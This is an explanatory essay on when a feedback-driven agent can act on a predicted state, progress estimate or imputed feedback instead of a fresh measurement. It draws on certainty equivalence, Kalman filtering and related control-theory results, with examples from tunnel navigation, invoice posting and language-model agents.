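# When an agent can safely act on predictions instead of measurements

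## The decision loop and the three kinds of prediction that enter it

An agent that acts in steps normally checks the result of each step before choosing the next. A thermostat reads the room temperature, switches the heating, and reads the temperature again. A navigator fixes the ship's position, sets a course, and fixes the position again some hours later. Control theory, the engineering of systems steered by feedback, has studied this cycle under uncertainty since the 1950s. Software agents built on language models now run the same cycle on files, databases and web pages.

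Checking takes time, money or somebody's attention, and sometimes no check is available. Agents therefore often act on a prediction, which is a value computed from a model and past data and used in place of a measurement. A measurement comes from the world after the event, through a sensor, a tool result, a test or a person's answer. The predictor is whatever produces the prediction, such as a filter, a learned simulator or the agent's own judgement. Most of these substitutions do no harm, but a few lead to serious errors, such as a navigation system placing a car hundreds of metres from its true position. It is hard to tell beforehand which substitutions will do harm.

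### The loop

The decision loop has a state, observations, actions and a cost. The state is whatever about the world matters for the task: where the car is, what the ledger contains. The agent receives an observation of it, usually partial and noisy, and chooses an action, which changes the state. The cost is a number for how badly things go, added up over the run. (Researchers in reinforcement learning use a reward instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

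At step $t$ the world is in state $s_t$, the agent receives observation $o_t$ and takes action $a_t$, and the next state $s_{t+1}$ depends on $s_t$, $a_t$ and chance. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such agents' settings, defines a policy as a rule that turns an agent's history of observations, actions and rewards into probabilities for its next action. The agent needs the history because it never sees $s_t$ itself. *PABU* (2026), which proposes a way for language-model agents to keep track of a task, gives the agent a belief, which is a running estimate of the state from partial observations and past actions. That agent does not see the reward during operation either.

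Anthropic's documentation page *agent loop* gives the example of a user asking an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads the code, edits it, runs the tests again, sees all three pass, and reports the fix. Suppose the agent skips the second test run because the edit looks right. The edit may well be right, but "the tests pass" is now a prediction, $\hat{o}_t$, in place of the observation $o_t$. The policy continues as before because it doesn't depend on where an entry in the history came from, and the next prediction builds on this one.

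### A tunnel and a ledger

A car on an open road gets its position from satellites. In a tunnel the signal disappears, and the car switches to dead reckoning. It takes its last known position and adds speed times elapsed time in the direction of travel. Wheel sensors and gyroscopes still measure speed and heading, but the car's position is now a prediction. A constant heading error of one degree moves the estimate about 17 metres sideways for every kilometre driven, and the car's own sensors don't reveal the error.

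*Route-Constrained Robust Fusion Estimation for MEMS/GNSS Integrated Navigation of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) uses recordings from a car in a long spiral tunnel in Hebei, China. On dead reckoning alone, the estimated position strayed up to 386.3 metres from the planned route in the long-tunnel recording. In another recording, where outside positioning occasionally returned between blocked segments, the largest deviation was 23.3 metres. Little can be concluded from the ratio of the two figures, because the recordings differ in more than the availability of fixes and the planned route only roughly approximates the car's true position. The pattern is still what one would expect from dead reckoning, since each estimate carries forward the error of the one before.

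To work out how long the car may continue, an engineer needs a figure for how fast its position error grows. *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026) reports that a simulated tractor kept tracking its position through a 20-second loss of satellite signal, but it doesn't give the position error at the end. Without a documented drift limit in centimetres per second, the navigation software has no basis for deciding when to request a new fix.

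Suppose a company gives a software agent 500 supplier invoices to enter in its ledger. For each one, the agent reads the invoice, sends a posting command, receives the reply "accepted", and adds one to a running total in its notes. The total reaches 500, but the agent never re-reads the ledger. If "accepted" meant only that the command had joined a queue, and a colleague locked the accounting period after invoice 211, the other 289 entries do not exist. Each reply was a measurement of whether the command had arrived, but only a prediction of what the ledger would contain, and nobody had marked it as a prediction.

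The invoice agent is invented, but Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) observed similar behavior in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*. They put eleven language models in charge of a simulated lending company for up to 132 months. Each month the agent could close the books, try to raise capital, or pass, and only closing the books gave an accurate picture of the company's finances. Closing the books made up 94.3% of the actions taken by two experienced finance professionals who played the same simulation, compared with between 0 and 28.1% for the models. GPT-5.4 gathered information in the first month but passed in 99.1% of its actions overall. It reasoned from what Han and colleagues call "increasingly stale data" for over two simulated years, and it ran out of cash in every run.

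Unread books may not have caused the companies to fail. Qwen3.5-9B closed its books most often of the eleven models and also survived most often, in 80% of runs, but Claude Haiku 4.5 closed them nearly as often, in 26.4% of its actions, and survived in only 20%. The professionals were also much better at raising money. The comparison does show that people who know the work habitually give up a lot to get a fresh measurement, while these models, from early 2026 or before, mostly did not.

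### What the prediction stands in for

Both examples replace an observation of the world with a **predicted state or tool output**. Sometimes the replacement is deliberate and brief. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes an agent that sends off a slow database query, predicts the answer, and continues reasoning from the prediction while the query runs. When the real answer arrives, the software keeps the advance work if the prediction matches and discards it otherwise. This agent's prediction is checked against a measurement within one step of the loop, while the invoice agent's is never checked. A world model, a learned model that predicts what the environment will return after an action, can supply a chain of such outputs with no real one in between.

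**Self-estimated progress** is the agent's estimate of how far the current state is from the goal. An agent can know the state perfectly and still get this wrong. For instance, it might enter all 500 invoices correctly and consider the task finished when the user also wanted them matched to purchase orders. Yet work often ends based on this estimate. In the simplest loop that Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes, the run stops when "Claude judges it has completed the task" or when it needs more context. The guide suggests a written instruction that the agent should never report a change to a user interface as complete just because the edit succeeded. It should first open the page, click the new control, and look for errors in the browser's console.

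**Predicted or imputed feedback** replaces an actual judgment of the work. For example, a reward model trained on past human ratings scores an answer that no person has read. Or an analyst who needs satisfaction ratings from 1,000 customers but has only 300 uses a model to fill in the other 700. Those 700 are imputed values, which are predictions entered in a data set in place of missing measurements. The same tool can provide either measured or predicted feedback. Anthropic describes a loop in which a separate evaluator model checks the user's condition each time the agent tries to stop, and sends the agent back to work if the condition is not met. The evaluator reads a measurement if the condition is a number of passing tests, but it predicts what a person would say if the condition is that the home page should look professional.

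These substitutions need different tests because their errors have different effects. A wrong position misdirects the next action, but a later measurement can reveal the error. A wrong estimate of progress can end the loop, and there may then be no later measurement to reveal it. Wrong feedback changes which actions count as good, so an agent that learns from it or uses it to choose its best attempt can get steadily better at something other than the intended task.

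### Distance from the last independent check

Measurement and prediction are not cleanly separate, because every instrument relies on a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's indication, such as the digits on a display, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object, such as "20±1 grams with a probability of 68%". Inferring the outcome from the indication requires assumptions about the instrument, the object and the surroundings. Even a measuring rod needs a correction, based on a theoretical equation, for the change of its length with temperature. In the car, a wheel sensor counts rotations, and converting them to metres requires an assumption about the size of the tyre. A satellite receiver computes its position from the arrival times of signals.

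It is more useful to ask how much time has passed and how many actions the agent has taken since its last independent check than to ask whether a value is raw or processed. An independent check is a value whose errors have a different origin from the predictor's. A satellite fix is an independent check on dead reckoning because a worn tyre, which throws off the dead reckoning, does not affect the fix. A test suite is an independent check on code if somebody else wrote the tests. If the same agent wrote both, it can misread the task the same way in each, and the wrong code will pass the tests. Anthropic recommends having a second agent with fresh context review code, because the first agent's reasoning does not influence it. This gives the review some independence, though two copies of one model may still miss the same errors.

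The check in the tunnel study is only partly independent. Cui and colleagues match the shape of the car's recent estimated path to the planned route on a map, then feed the resulting position into the navigation system as if it were an observation. This reduces the worst deviation in the long-tunnel recording from 386.3 metres to 22.7. But deviation here means distance from the planned route, and the method pulls the estimate towards that route, so some of the improvement is built in. If the driver had turned off the route, the same correction could have made a wrong position look right. Cui and colleagues reject poor matches, and leave validation against an independent record of the car's position to future work.

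### Predict, measure, correct

The standard method for combining a prediction with a measurement is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960 and the Apollo spacecraft used for navigation. In each cycle, the filter predicts the state from the previous estimate and a model of the motion, and calculates how uncertain that prediction is. When a measurement arrives, the filter computes the innovation, which is the difference between the measurement and the value predicted for it, and moves the estimate by a fraction of that difference. The fraction is larger when the prediction is more uncertain relative to the measurement.

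Suppose the filter predicts that the car is 1,000 metres along a road, with a standard error of 10 metres, and a satellite fix measures it at 1,012 metres, with a standard error of 5 metres. The innovation, which is the measurement minus the prediction, is 12 metres. The weight on the innovation is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the two variances, $100/(100+25) = 0.8$, so the estimate moves by 9.6 metres to 1,009.6 metres. Its new standard error is about 4.5 metres, smaller than that of either input.

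In the tunnel there is no correction, so the estimate is simply the prediction, and its stated uncertainty grows at a rate the designers guessed. *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* assumes that noise grows linearly with the length of the outage, at a rate tuned by hand to a simulated sensor. This rule will understate the uncertainty after long outages. An agent that uses its stated uncertainty to decide whether it needs a measurement may therefore be relying on its least accurate figure. It can detect the problem only when measurements return and differ from the predictions by more than the filter's stated uncertainty allows.

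A controller must decide how to act on the estimate a filter supplies. Certainty equivalence holds when the best action under uncertainty is the one that would be best if the estimate were the true value. Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957 established this property for systems with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* demonstrates numerically that more noise in such systems raises the expected cost but doesn't change the rule for choosing actions.

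### What "safe" means

An agent can safely act on a prediction if the expected extra loss compared with measuring first is small and the worst plausible error can be undone or tolerated. The extra loss is the expected loss from acting on the prediction minus the expected loss from measuring first, which includes the time and resources the measurement takes. How much extra loss is acceptable depends on the owner of the task.

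Accuracy alone settles neither condition. Suppose the invoice agent's prediction that an entry has reached the ledger is right 99% of the time. Re-reading an entry costs 10 cents, and a missing entry that nobody notices costs $100 to trace and repair, 1,000 times as much. For each invoice:

- acting on the prediction costs 0.01 × $100 = $1.00 on average;
- re-reading the ledger costs $0.10, if re-reading catches every error in time.

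Relying on the prediction costs an average of $1 per invoice, ten times the 10 cents it costs to re-read the invoice. Over 500 invoices, the expected cost is $500 against $50, and if the errors are independent, the chance of having none is below 1%. Re-reading would still be cheaper if it caught only nine errors in ten, at 20 cents per invoice. If re-reading is perfect, the two options cost the same when the prediction's error rate equals the cost of re-reading divided by the cost of an error. Here that rate is 0.1%, so the prediction would have to be right 99.9% of the time. If a missing entry cost only $5, the same 99% accurate prediction would be the better choice, at 5 cents per invoice against 10.

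The second condition is needed because an average doesn't show whether errors are spread across runs or concentrated in a few. An agent that loses each of 500 entries with a probability of 1% loses five entries per run on average. So does an agent that loses all 500 in one run out of 100 and none in the others. The expected loss is $500 per run for both, but the second agent will probably have many perfect runs before it causes a $50,000 repair, which only a large firm may be able to afford.

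Whether an error can be undone depends more on the action than on the predictor. A wrong ledger entry can usually be reversed, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. *SPECMEM* (2026) tests this with software that drafts an agent's next tool call and can run the draft before verification finishes. If the tool moves money or deletes data, the effect remains even if the verifier then rejects the draft. The experiment used 14 tools with irreversible effects and 7 harmless ones, in simulated streams of 400 calls. A rule that never ran the 14 early caused no irreversible harm, by construction, but it made about 41 correct drafts per stream wait for verification. About 214 harmless calls per stream still ran early.

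## Test whether the estimate can be treated as the true value

An agent that can't measure, or decides not to, must still use its estimate to choose an action. The simplest policy is to treat the estimate as the true value. Control theorists have worked out exactly when this policy is optimal, and roughly how much worse it does than the best policy in other cases.

### The theorem

Certainty equivalence holds if a loop meets four conditions:

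- The dynamics are linear. The next state is a fixed multiple of the current state plus a fixed multiple of the action.
- The noise is additive. Disturbances add to the state and to the observations, and their size doesn't depend on the state or the action.
- The cost is quadratic. A miss of two units costs four times as much as a miss of one, in either direction.
- The estimate is the conditional mean, which is the average of the possible states, weighted by their probabilities given the observations so far.

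In such a loop, an agent that treats its estimate as the true state does as well as any policy with the same observations.

The theorem grew out of factory planning. Klein, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, describes how the US Air Force and Navy paid a group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, including Herbert Simon, to find rules for setting production, workforce and inventory when demand is uncertain. The rule had to be simple enough for a middle manager to set up in a few hours on a desk calculator, and for a worker without mathematical training to update in five minutes once a month. A quadratic cost gives such a rule because the planner needs only the average of the demand forecast. Bricker's lecture notes on this kind of model show that the best decision is then a linear function of the current state. Theil had already published related work on economic policy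 in 1954. By Klein's account, what the Carnegie group could compute shaped its models, so the quadratic cost is partly a convenience, and a new task may not have one.

The one-step case takes a line of algebra. Let $x$ be an unknown quantity with mean $m$, let $u$ be the number the agent chooses, and let the cost be the squared miss. Split the miss $x-u$ into $(x-m)+(m-u)$ and square it:

$$E[(x-u)^2] = E[(x-m)^2] + 2(m-u)\,E[x-m] + (m-u)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(x) + (m-u)^2$$

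The middle term vanishes because $x$ equals $m$ on average. The action $u$ doesn't affect the variance, so the best action is $u=m$. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, choosing 100 gives an average squared error of 100, and choosing 105 gives 125. With a standard deviation of 20, the same choices give 400 and 425. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the average squared error of the best action, but the best action is still 100.

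A perfect measurement would reduce the loss to zero, so its value equals the variance, which is 100 in the first case and 400 in the second. Certainty equivalence therefore determines how to act on an estimate, but not whether the estimate is good enough. An agent can follow the rule perfectly and still act unsafely if measuring first would have prevented a large loss.

### Many steps

Over many steps, the state $s_t$, action $a_t$ and observation $o_t$ follow

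$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + w_t, \qquad o_t = C s_t + v_t$$

where $w_t$ and $v_t$ are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are known matrices. The cost adds up $s_t^\top Q s_t + a_t^\top R a_t$ over the run, so $Q$ sets the price of deviations and $R$ the price of effort. The best control law is

$$a_t = -F_t\,\hat{s}_t$$

The Kalman filter uses the noise levels, but not the costs, to compute the estimate $\hat{s}_t$. The gain $F_t$ does depend on the costs. It comes from the Riccati equation, a recursion that runs backwards from the last step and doesn't involve the noise levels.

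For instance, let $s_t$ be a car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane, and simplify the steering to $s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t + w_t$. If the penalty at each step is $s_t^2 + a_t^2$ and the run is long, the gain settles at 0.618, so the car should correct about 62% of its estimated deviation at every step, whether the estimate is accurate to a centimetre or a metre.

Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, prove the law by starting with an agent that knows every disturbance in advance. This agent would choose $-F_t s_t$ plus a weighted sum of present and future disturbances. A real agent has to average that action over everything it doesn't know. Its observations so far carry no information about present and future disturbances, so the weighted sum averages to zero, and the unknown $s_t$ averages to $\hat{s}_t$.

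Van de Water and Willems use this average to define certainty equivalence because the usual recipe of replacing every random quantity by its mean is ambiguous. If a car's speed is equally likely to be 10 or 20 metres per second, the mean speed is 15 and its square is 225, but the mean of the squared speed is 250. Braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, so an agent that uses the mean speed will underestimate the mean braking distance by 10%.

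Treating the most likely value as the true value can also lead to a worse decision. If a bill is $0 with 90% probability and $100 with 10%, the most likely bill is $0 and the mean is $10. If the penalty is the squared error, planning for $0 gives an average penalty of 1,000, while planning for $10 gives 900. A predictor that returns a single best guess should therefore label it, for example as the mean or the most likely value.

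### A lopsided cost

Quadratic costs are symmetric, but many real costs are higher for errors in one direction. Suppose an agent sets aside cash for next week's bills, and its forecast of the amount needed is a normal distribution with a mean of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000. Each $1,000 of shortfall costs $9 in emergency borrowing, while each $1,000 left idle costs $1 in lost interest.

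Setting aside another $1,000 saves $9 if the bills turn out higher and wastes $1 if they don't. This is worth doing until the cash has a 9/(9+1), or 90%, chance of covering the bills. For a normal distribution, that point is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, at about $112,800. The expected cost is then $17.55, compared with $39.89 for an agent that treats its estimate as the true value and sets aside $100,000. If the standard deviation were $20,000, the best amount to set aside would be about $125,600, so the best action here depends on the uncertainty as well as the estimate.

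The agent needs to estimate its own uncertainty, but even a rough estimate helps a lot. If it assumes a standard deviation of $5,000 when the true value is $10,000, it sets aside about $106,400 and pays $22.18. That recovers most of the saving, even though the agent is badly overconfident.

The cash problem lacks certainty equivalence but still has separation, the weaker property that a designer can build the estimator and the rule for choosing actions separately without making the decisions worse. One program can forecast the bills without data on what a shortage costs, and a second can pick the 90% point however the forecast was made. The forecaster has to pass on a probability distribution instead of a single number. If the agent's notes give only $100,000 for next week's bills, the second program can't find the 90% point.

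The two names are easy to confuse, and *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) uses both for the basic theorem. The difference shows in the paper's extension to a decision maker who doesn't fully trust the model and wants a rule that works well across similar models. The first step, finding the best action for a given forecast, stays the same. In the second step, the decision maker forecasts with a deliberately pessimistic version of the model. The size of the noise now affects the action, so ordinary certainty equivalence no longer holds, but the work still divides into two steps. The steps are less separate than in the cash problem, because the right kind of pessimism depends on which errors do the most harm.

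### A cliff

A cost can also jump at a threshold. Suppose the centre of a car's lane is one metre from the kerb, and the car steers to keep its estimated position there. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.3 metres, the probability that the car is over the kerb is about 0.04%. At 0.6 metres, it is 4.8%. The variance rises fourfold, but the chance of hitting the kerb rises about 110-fold. A quadratic cost reflects only the rise in variance, so minimising it would make the car steer the same way in both cases. Slowing down or moving away from the kerb would be more sensible.

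A sharp change in cost matters only if the system can reach it. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli, 2014) studies linear systems with hard limits on the state and the action. These limits divide the states into regions, each with a different quadratic function for the future cost. The paper's algorithm finds states from which the best action keeps the system within one region whatever the disturbance. In those states, certainty equivalence, which means treating the estimate as the true value, remains optimal. In the paper's example of a building heated and cooled through its concrete slabs, it was optimal over the whole operating range. A designer may therefore be able to treat an estimate as true in the middle of the range and switch to a more cautious rule near the edges.

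The predictor can also fail abruptly. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, analyse controllers that treat the output of a learned sensor, such as a camera with a trained position estimator, as the true position. They construct a system that drifts away from its target unless the controller keeps correcting it. Its sensor is perfect within a certain range, except at one point, where it reads zero. It also reads zero everywhere outside the range. One command takes the system to the bad point, where the controller detects no deviation to correct. The next takes it to the edge of the range, where the reading is again zero, and the system drifts from its target without limit.

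In this example, the sensor's average error within its range is zero, because the error at a single point doesn't affect the average. Dean and Recht conclude that a safe loop needs a limit on the error at every point the system may visit. That takes a lot of data, because their bound on the performance loss shrinks with the number of training samples $N$ in proportion to $N^{-1/(p+4)}$, where $p$ is the number of state dimensions the sensor has to recover. For a position on a plane, $p$ is 2, and halving the bound takes 64 times as many samples. An accuracy score averaged over a test set is much easier to obtain, but it can't rule out a failure like this one.

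### An action with an uncertain effect

So far the agent has known what its actions do. But central banks change interest rates without knowing how strongly the economy will respond. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) found that the best policy under this uncertainty differs significantly from the best policy under certainty.

Let $d$ be the correction a system needs, and let an action of size $u$ change the system by $gu$, where the gain $g$ has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected squared miss is

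$$E[(d-gu)^2] = (d-u)^2 + \sigma^2u^2$$

The uncertain part now contains $u$, because a larger action brings more uncertainty with it. The minimum lies at $u = d/(1+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$, the agent should make half the correction that certainty equivalence would recommend, and doing so halves the cost. For a needed correction of 10, where doing nothing costs 100:

| Standard deviation of the gain | Best action | Cost of the full correction | Cost of the best action |
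|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 25 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 2 | 400 | 80 |

Uncertainty in the gain hardly matters when its standard deviation is a tenth of its mean. When the standard deviation equals the mean, making the full correction is on average no better than doing nothing, and when it is larger, the full correction is worse.

Alan Blinder, an economist and central banker, turned this into a rule of thumb. Policymakers should work out the right response while ignoring uncertainty, "and then do less" (quoted in *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy*, a 1999 Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper). *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules*, a 1999 Bank of England working paper, tested the idea in a five-equation model of the British economy. More additive noise didn't change how strongly policy should respond to shocks, but more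 uncertainty about the effects of policy called for a weaker response, as Brainard's analysis predicts.

However, the agent should sometimes do more than the certainty-equivalent action. The formula assumes that the gain is unrelated to the size of the problem. If both are uncertain, the best action is $E[gd]/E[g^2]$, which can exceed the mean of $d$ if the action works best when the need is greatest. For example, let $d$ have mean 10 and standard deviation 15, let $g$ have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. The best action is then 11, slightly more than the certainty-equivalent 10. The formula also leaves out anything the agent might learn about the gain by acting.

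Some problems can still be solved when certainty equivalence fails. *Stochastic Control with Affine Dynamics and Extended Quadratic Costs* (Barratt and Boyd, 2018) shows how to compute the best policy when the dynamics are random, as long as they are linear apart from a constant term and the costs are quadratic. The recursion has to include the variances as well as the means.

### When the conditions nearly hold

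Few real loops meet all the conditions, so it matters how quickly the loss grows as they fail. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, put a ceiling on it for a very wide class of systems. The dynamics may be nonlinear, the cost need not be quadratic, and the estimator can be anything from a Kalman filter to the last reading. The agent finds the best policy for a fully visible state and applies it to the estimate. The ceiling depends on the following quantities:

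- The estimation error $\eta_t$ is the expected distance between the true state and the estimate, given the agent's history, for the worst possible history.
- $F^c_t(x)$ limits how much the cost of a step can differ between two states a distance $x$ apart.
- $F^P_t(x)$ does the same for the probability distribution of the next state. The difference between two distributions is the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one into the other.
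- $V_t$ is the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards for an agent that sees the state, and $\mathrm{Lip}(V_t)$ is its steepest slope.

By their Theorem 1, the policy's expected cost from step $t$ to the final step $T$ exceeds that of the best policy with the same observations by at most $2\alpha_t$, where

$$\alpha_t = \varepsilon_t + \sum_{\tau=t}^{T-1}\left[\delta_\tau\,\mathrm{Lip}(V_{\tau+1}) + \varepsilon_{\tau+1}\right], \qquad \varepsilon_t = F^c_t(\eta_t), \qquad \delta_t = F^P_t(\eta_t) + \eta_{t+1}$$

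Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the error in judging the current cost, and $\delta_t$ is the error in predicting the next estimate. Multiplying $\delta_t$ by the slope converts it into future cost.

For example, a machine might read its own position to within 0.1 metres and run for three steps. Each metre from the target costs $1 per step, up to a maximum because the theorem requires bounded costs. Two positions a metre apart stay a metre apart after the same action. Then each $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.1 and each $\delta$ at most 0.2. The slope is at most 1 at the last step and 2 at the step before. This gives $\alpha_1 = 0.1 + (0.2 \times 2 + 0.1) + (0.2 \times 1 + 0.1) = 0.9$, so treating the reading as the true position costs at most $1.80 more than the best possible policy.

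For ten steps the ceiling is $20. If the gap between two positions halved at each step, the ceiling would be about $6.80, and if the gap doubled, about $610. A low ceiling is reassuring, but the actual loss may be far smaller than a high one suggests. A loop that meets the conditions of the original theorem loses nothing, however noisy its readings.

The bound is too loose to help when the cost jumps between nearby states. If the jump is $50,000, $F^c_t$ is at least 50,000 however close the two states are, and the ceiling never drops below $100,000. Bozkurt and colleagues allow for a sensor that sometimes fails. If 99% of readings are within 0.1 metres and the rest within 10 metres, $\eta_t$ is at most 0.199 metres, so the ceiling only about doubles. But the failure probability must stay at or below 1% whatever has happened before. A car in a tunnel doesn't meet that requirement, because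 one missing satellite fix makes it likely that the next will be missing too. The policy also doesn't suit a loop with a cheap sensing action, as Bozkurt and colleagues point out, because an agent that treats its estimate as the true value will never use that action to check it.

An agent may also treat its model of the system as true. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) studies an agent that estimates the system matrices $A$ and $B$ from data, then designs its controller as if the estimates were exact. For small model errors, the quadratic objective it minimizes exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times the square of the error. A small model error shifts the controller's gain by a proportional amount, and because the objective is smooth and flat at its minimum, it rises only with the square of that shift.

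The lane example illustrates both the rule and its limit. The car uses the gain of 0.618, which is right if a steering action of one unit moves it by one unit. If the true effect is different, the car pays more than it would with the right gain:

| True effect, relative to the model | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.15% |
| 1.2 times | 0.6% |
| 2 times | 21% |
| 3 times | 364% |
| 3.24 times or more | no limit |

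Doubling the error from 10% to 20% roughly quadruples the extra loss, but both amounts are trivial. When the true effect is three times the assumed one, the car overshoots the centre by 85% of its deviation at each step. At 3.24 times or more, the overshoot is at least as large as the deviation being corrected, and the deviations grow without limit.

The guarantee covers a much smaller range of errors than the table does. For the lane example, the constant in the first theorem of Mania and colleagues is about 1.35 million (with a noise variance of 1), and the theorem applies only to errors below about 0.1%, although an error of 10% is harmless. They also compare their result with an earlier method that protects against model error. That method's guaranteed loss grows in direct proportion to the error, which is worse for small errors, but its guarantee holds for larger ones. They conclude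 that protection is important when the uncertainty is moderate. An agent with plenty of data on its system can do without it.

How small an error must be depends on the system, and Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that no universal threshold exists. LQG stands for linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, the setting in which the theorem holds exactly. A margin is how far the real system can depart from the model before the loop becomes unstable. Controllers of this type have generous margins when they can measure the whole state, but Doyle showed that they have no guaranteed margins when a Kalman filter estimates the state instead.

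His counterexample has two state variables, and the sensor measures only one. The estimate is the best available and the controller is optimal for the model, but together they tolerate almost no error in the model. The controller has gain $f$ and the filter has gain $d$. The loop becomes unstable once the action's true effect exceeds the assumed effect by a fraction $1/(df)$. With both gains at 10, an actuator just over 1% stronger than the model assumes makes the loop unstable. With both at 100, the limit is 0.01%. If the sensors measured both variables, the controller with a gain of 10 would keep the system stable for any effect greater than a fifth of the assumed one.

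This is consistent with the quadratic rule of Mania and colleagues, which can hold only for errors too small to make the loop unstable. In Doyle's example, that range can be as narrow as one likes. The example doesn't show how often practical designs come close to this, and it is unusual in that one disturbance hits both variables at once. Doyle advised engineers to test the margins of each design. He also suggested designing the filter for disturbances that don't exist. In a version of his example where the invented disturbance enters at the same point as the action, making it very large restores most of the margin. The filter then relies more on measurements and less on its model, so it tolerates a wrong model better but loses some accuracy when the model is right.

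### Questions to put to a real loop

Software agents built on language models rarely work with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and often their estimates aren't numbers. The invoice agent's estimate is that an entry is in the ledger, with a probability of 99%. Treating this as true means rounding 99% up to 100%, and there is no average state halfway between an entry and no entry. The theorem offers such an agent no protection, but the ways in which it fails suggest what to ask:

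- Is the cost lopsided? The owner of the task can price an error in each direction. For the invoice agent, an unnecessary check costs 10 cents and a missing entry $100. With a gap like that, the agent needs a probability as well as a best guess, and should lean towards the cheaper error.
- Is there a cliff? Typical ones are a kerb, an overdraft limit and the close of an accounting period. The agent then needs the probability of going over the edge, which it can't get from an average error.
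- Is the effect of the action itself uncertain? Past commands and their measured results give the spread of the gain. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, a full correction costs 1% more than the best one, and if the two are equal it costs twice as much. For the invoice agent, the effect of a posting command fell from one entry to none after invoice 211.

If the answer to all three is no, as for a car near the middle of a wide, open road, the agent can act as though the estimate were true. If any answer is yes, the agent still may not need to measure. The agent with the bills cut its expected cost from $39.89 to $17.55 by setting aside $112,800 instead of $100,000, so learning the exact amount would save it only the remaining $17.55. If it could learn the amount by calling the suppliers, the calls would be worth making at $5 but not at $25. An agent that set aside only $100,000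 would gain from calling even at $25.

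## Check whether acting changes what the agent will know

An agent that calls the suppliers learns what the bills come to without changing them. Other actions change both the world and what the agent knows. A shop that raises a price changes its revenue that week and also learns something about its customers. In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum named this the dual effect, meaning that an action affects both the state and how uncertain the agent will be later. When an agent acts partly to learn, control engineers call it probing.

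Certainty equivalence ignores the dual effect. An agent that treats its estimate as the true value places no value on new information, so it skips even the sensing action that Bozkurt and colleagues mention, which takes little effort.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) describe a small game that shows how much an agent can lose this way. The agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and leaves the tiger where it is. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.

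With no hint, opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. After one hint, the agent can open the other door and be right 85% of the time, which is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second hint that agrees with the first raises the probability to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or 97%, and opening is at last worth something. Two hints that disagree cancel out, so only the lead of one side over the other matters:

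| Lead in hints | Probability that the tiger is on that side | Average result of opening the other door, before listening costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | +6.7 |
| 3 | 99.5% | +9.4 |

Kaelbling and colleagues solve a version in which the game restarts after each opening and later rewards count for less. The best plan is to listen until one side leads by two, which takes 2.7 listens on average and earns about 4 per round. (With only one round and no discounting, a lead of three would be slightly better, at about 5.2.) If the agent hears correctly only 65% of the time, it should wait for a lead of five, which takes about 15 listens.

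An agent that acts on its best guess treats that guess as the tiger's true location. If it really knew the location, it would lose 1 by listening and learn nothing, so it never listens and opens a door at once. It expects to earn 10 but gets −45 on average. A free hint before each round would reduce its average loss to 6.5, but it would still open a door too early.

The better agent plans with the probability instead of the best guess. It listens because doing so moves that probability to a point where opening a door is worth more, so it doesn't need a bonus for curiosity.

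### Actions that leave the uncertainty alone

The linear systems of the certainty equivalence theorem have no dual effect, and a short calculation shows why. The agent knows its own action, so it predicts the next state, $As_t + Ba_t + w_t$, as $A\hat{s}_t + Ba_t$. Subtracting the prediction from the state, and writing $e_t$ for the error $s_t - \hat{s}_t$, gives a prediction error of

$$Ae_t + w_t$$

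The action has cancelled out, so the agent is equally unsure of the car's position after a hard turn or a gentle one. The next measurement reduces that uncertainty by an amount that depends on the noise levels, not the action. Since every action yields the same amount of information, the agent loses nothing by ignoring information gain when it chooses one.

In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse tried to turn this into an exact condition. They kept the linear dynamics and quadratic cost but allowed any kind of sensor. They stated a theorem that certainty equivalence holds for every choice of cost weights if and only if past actions do not affect the covariance of the estimation error, which measures the remaining uncertainty. An engineer could then check whichever property was easier and infer the other.

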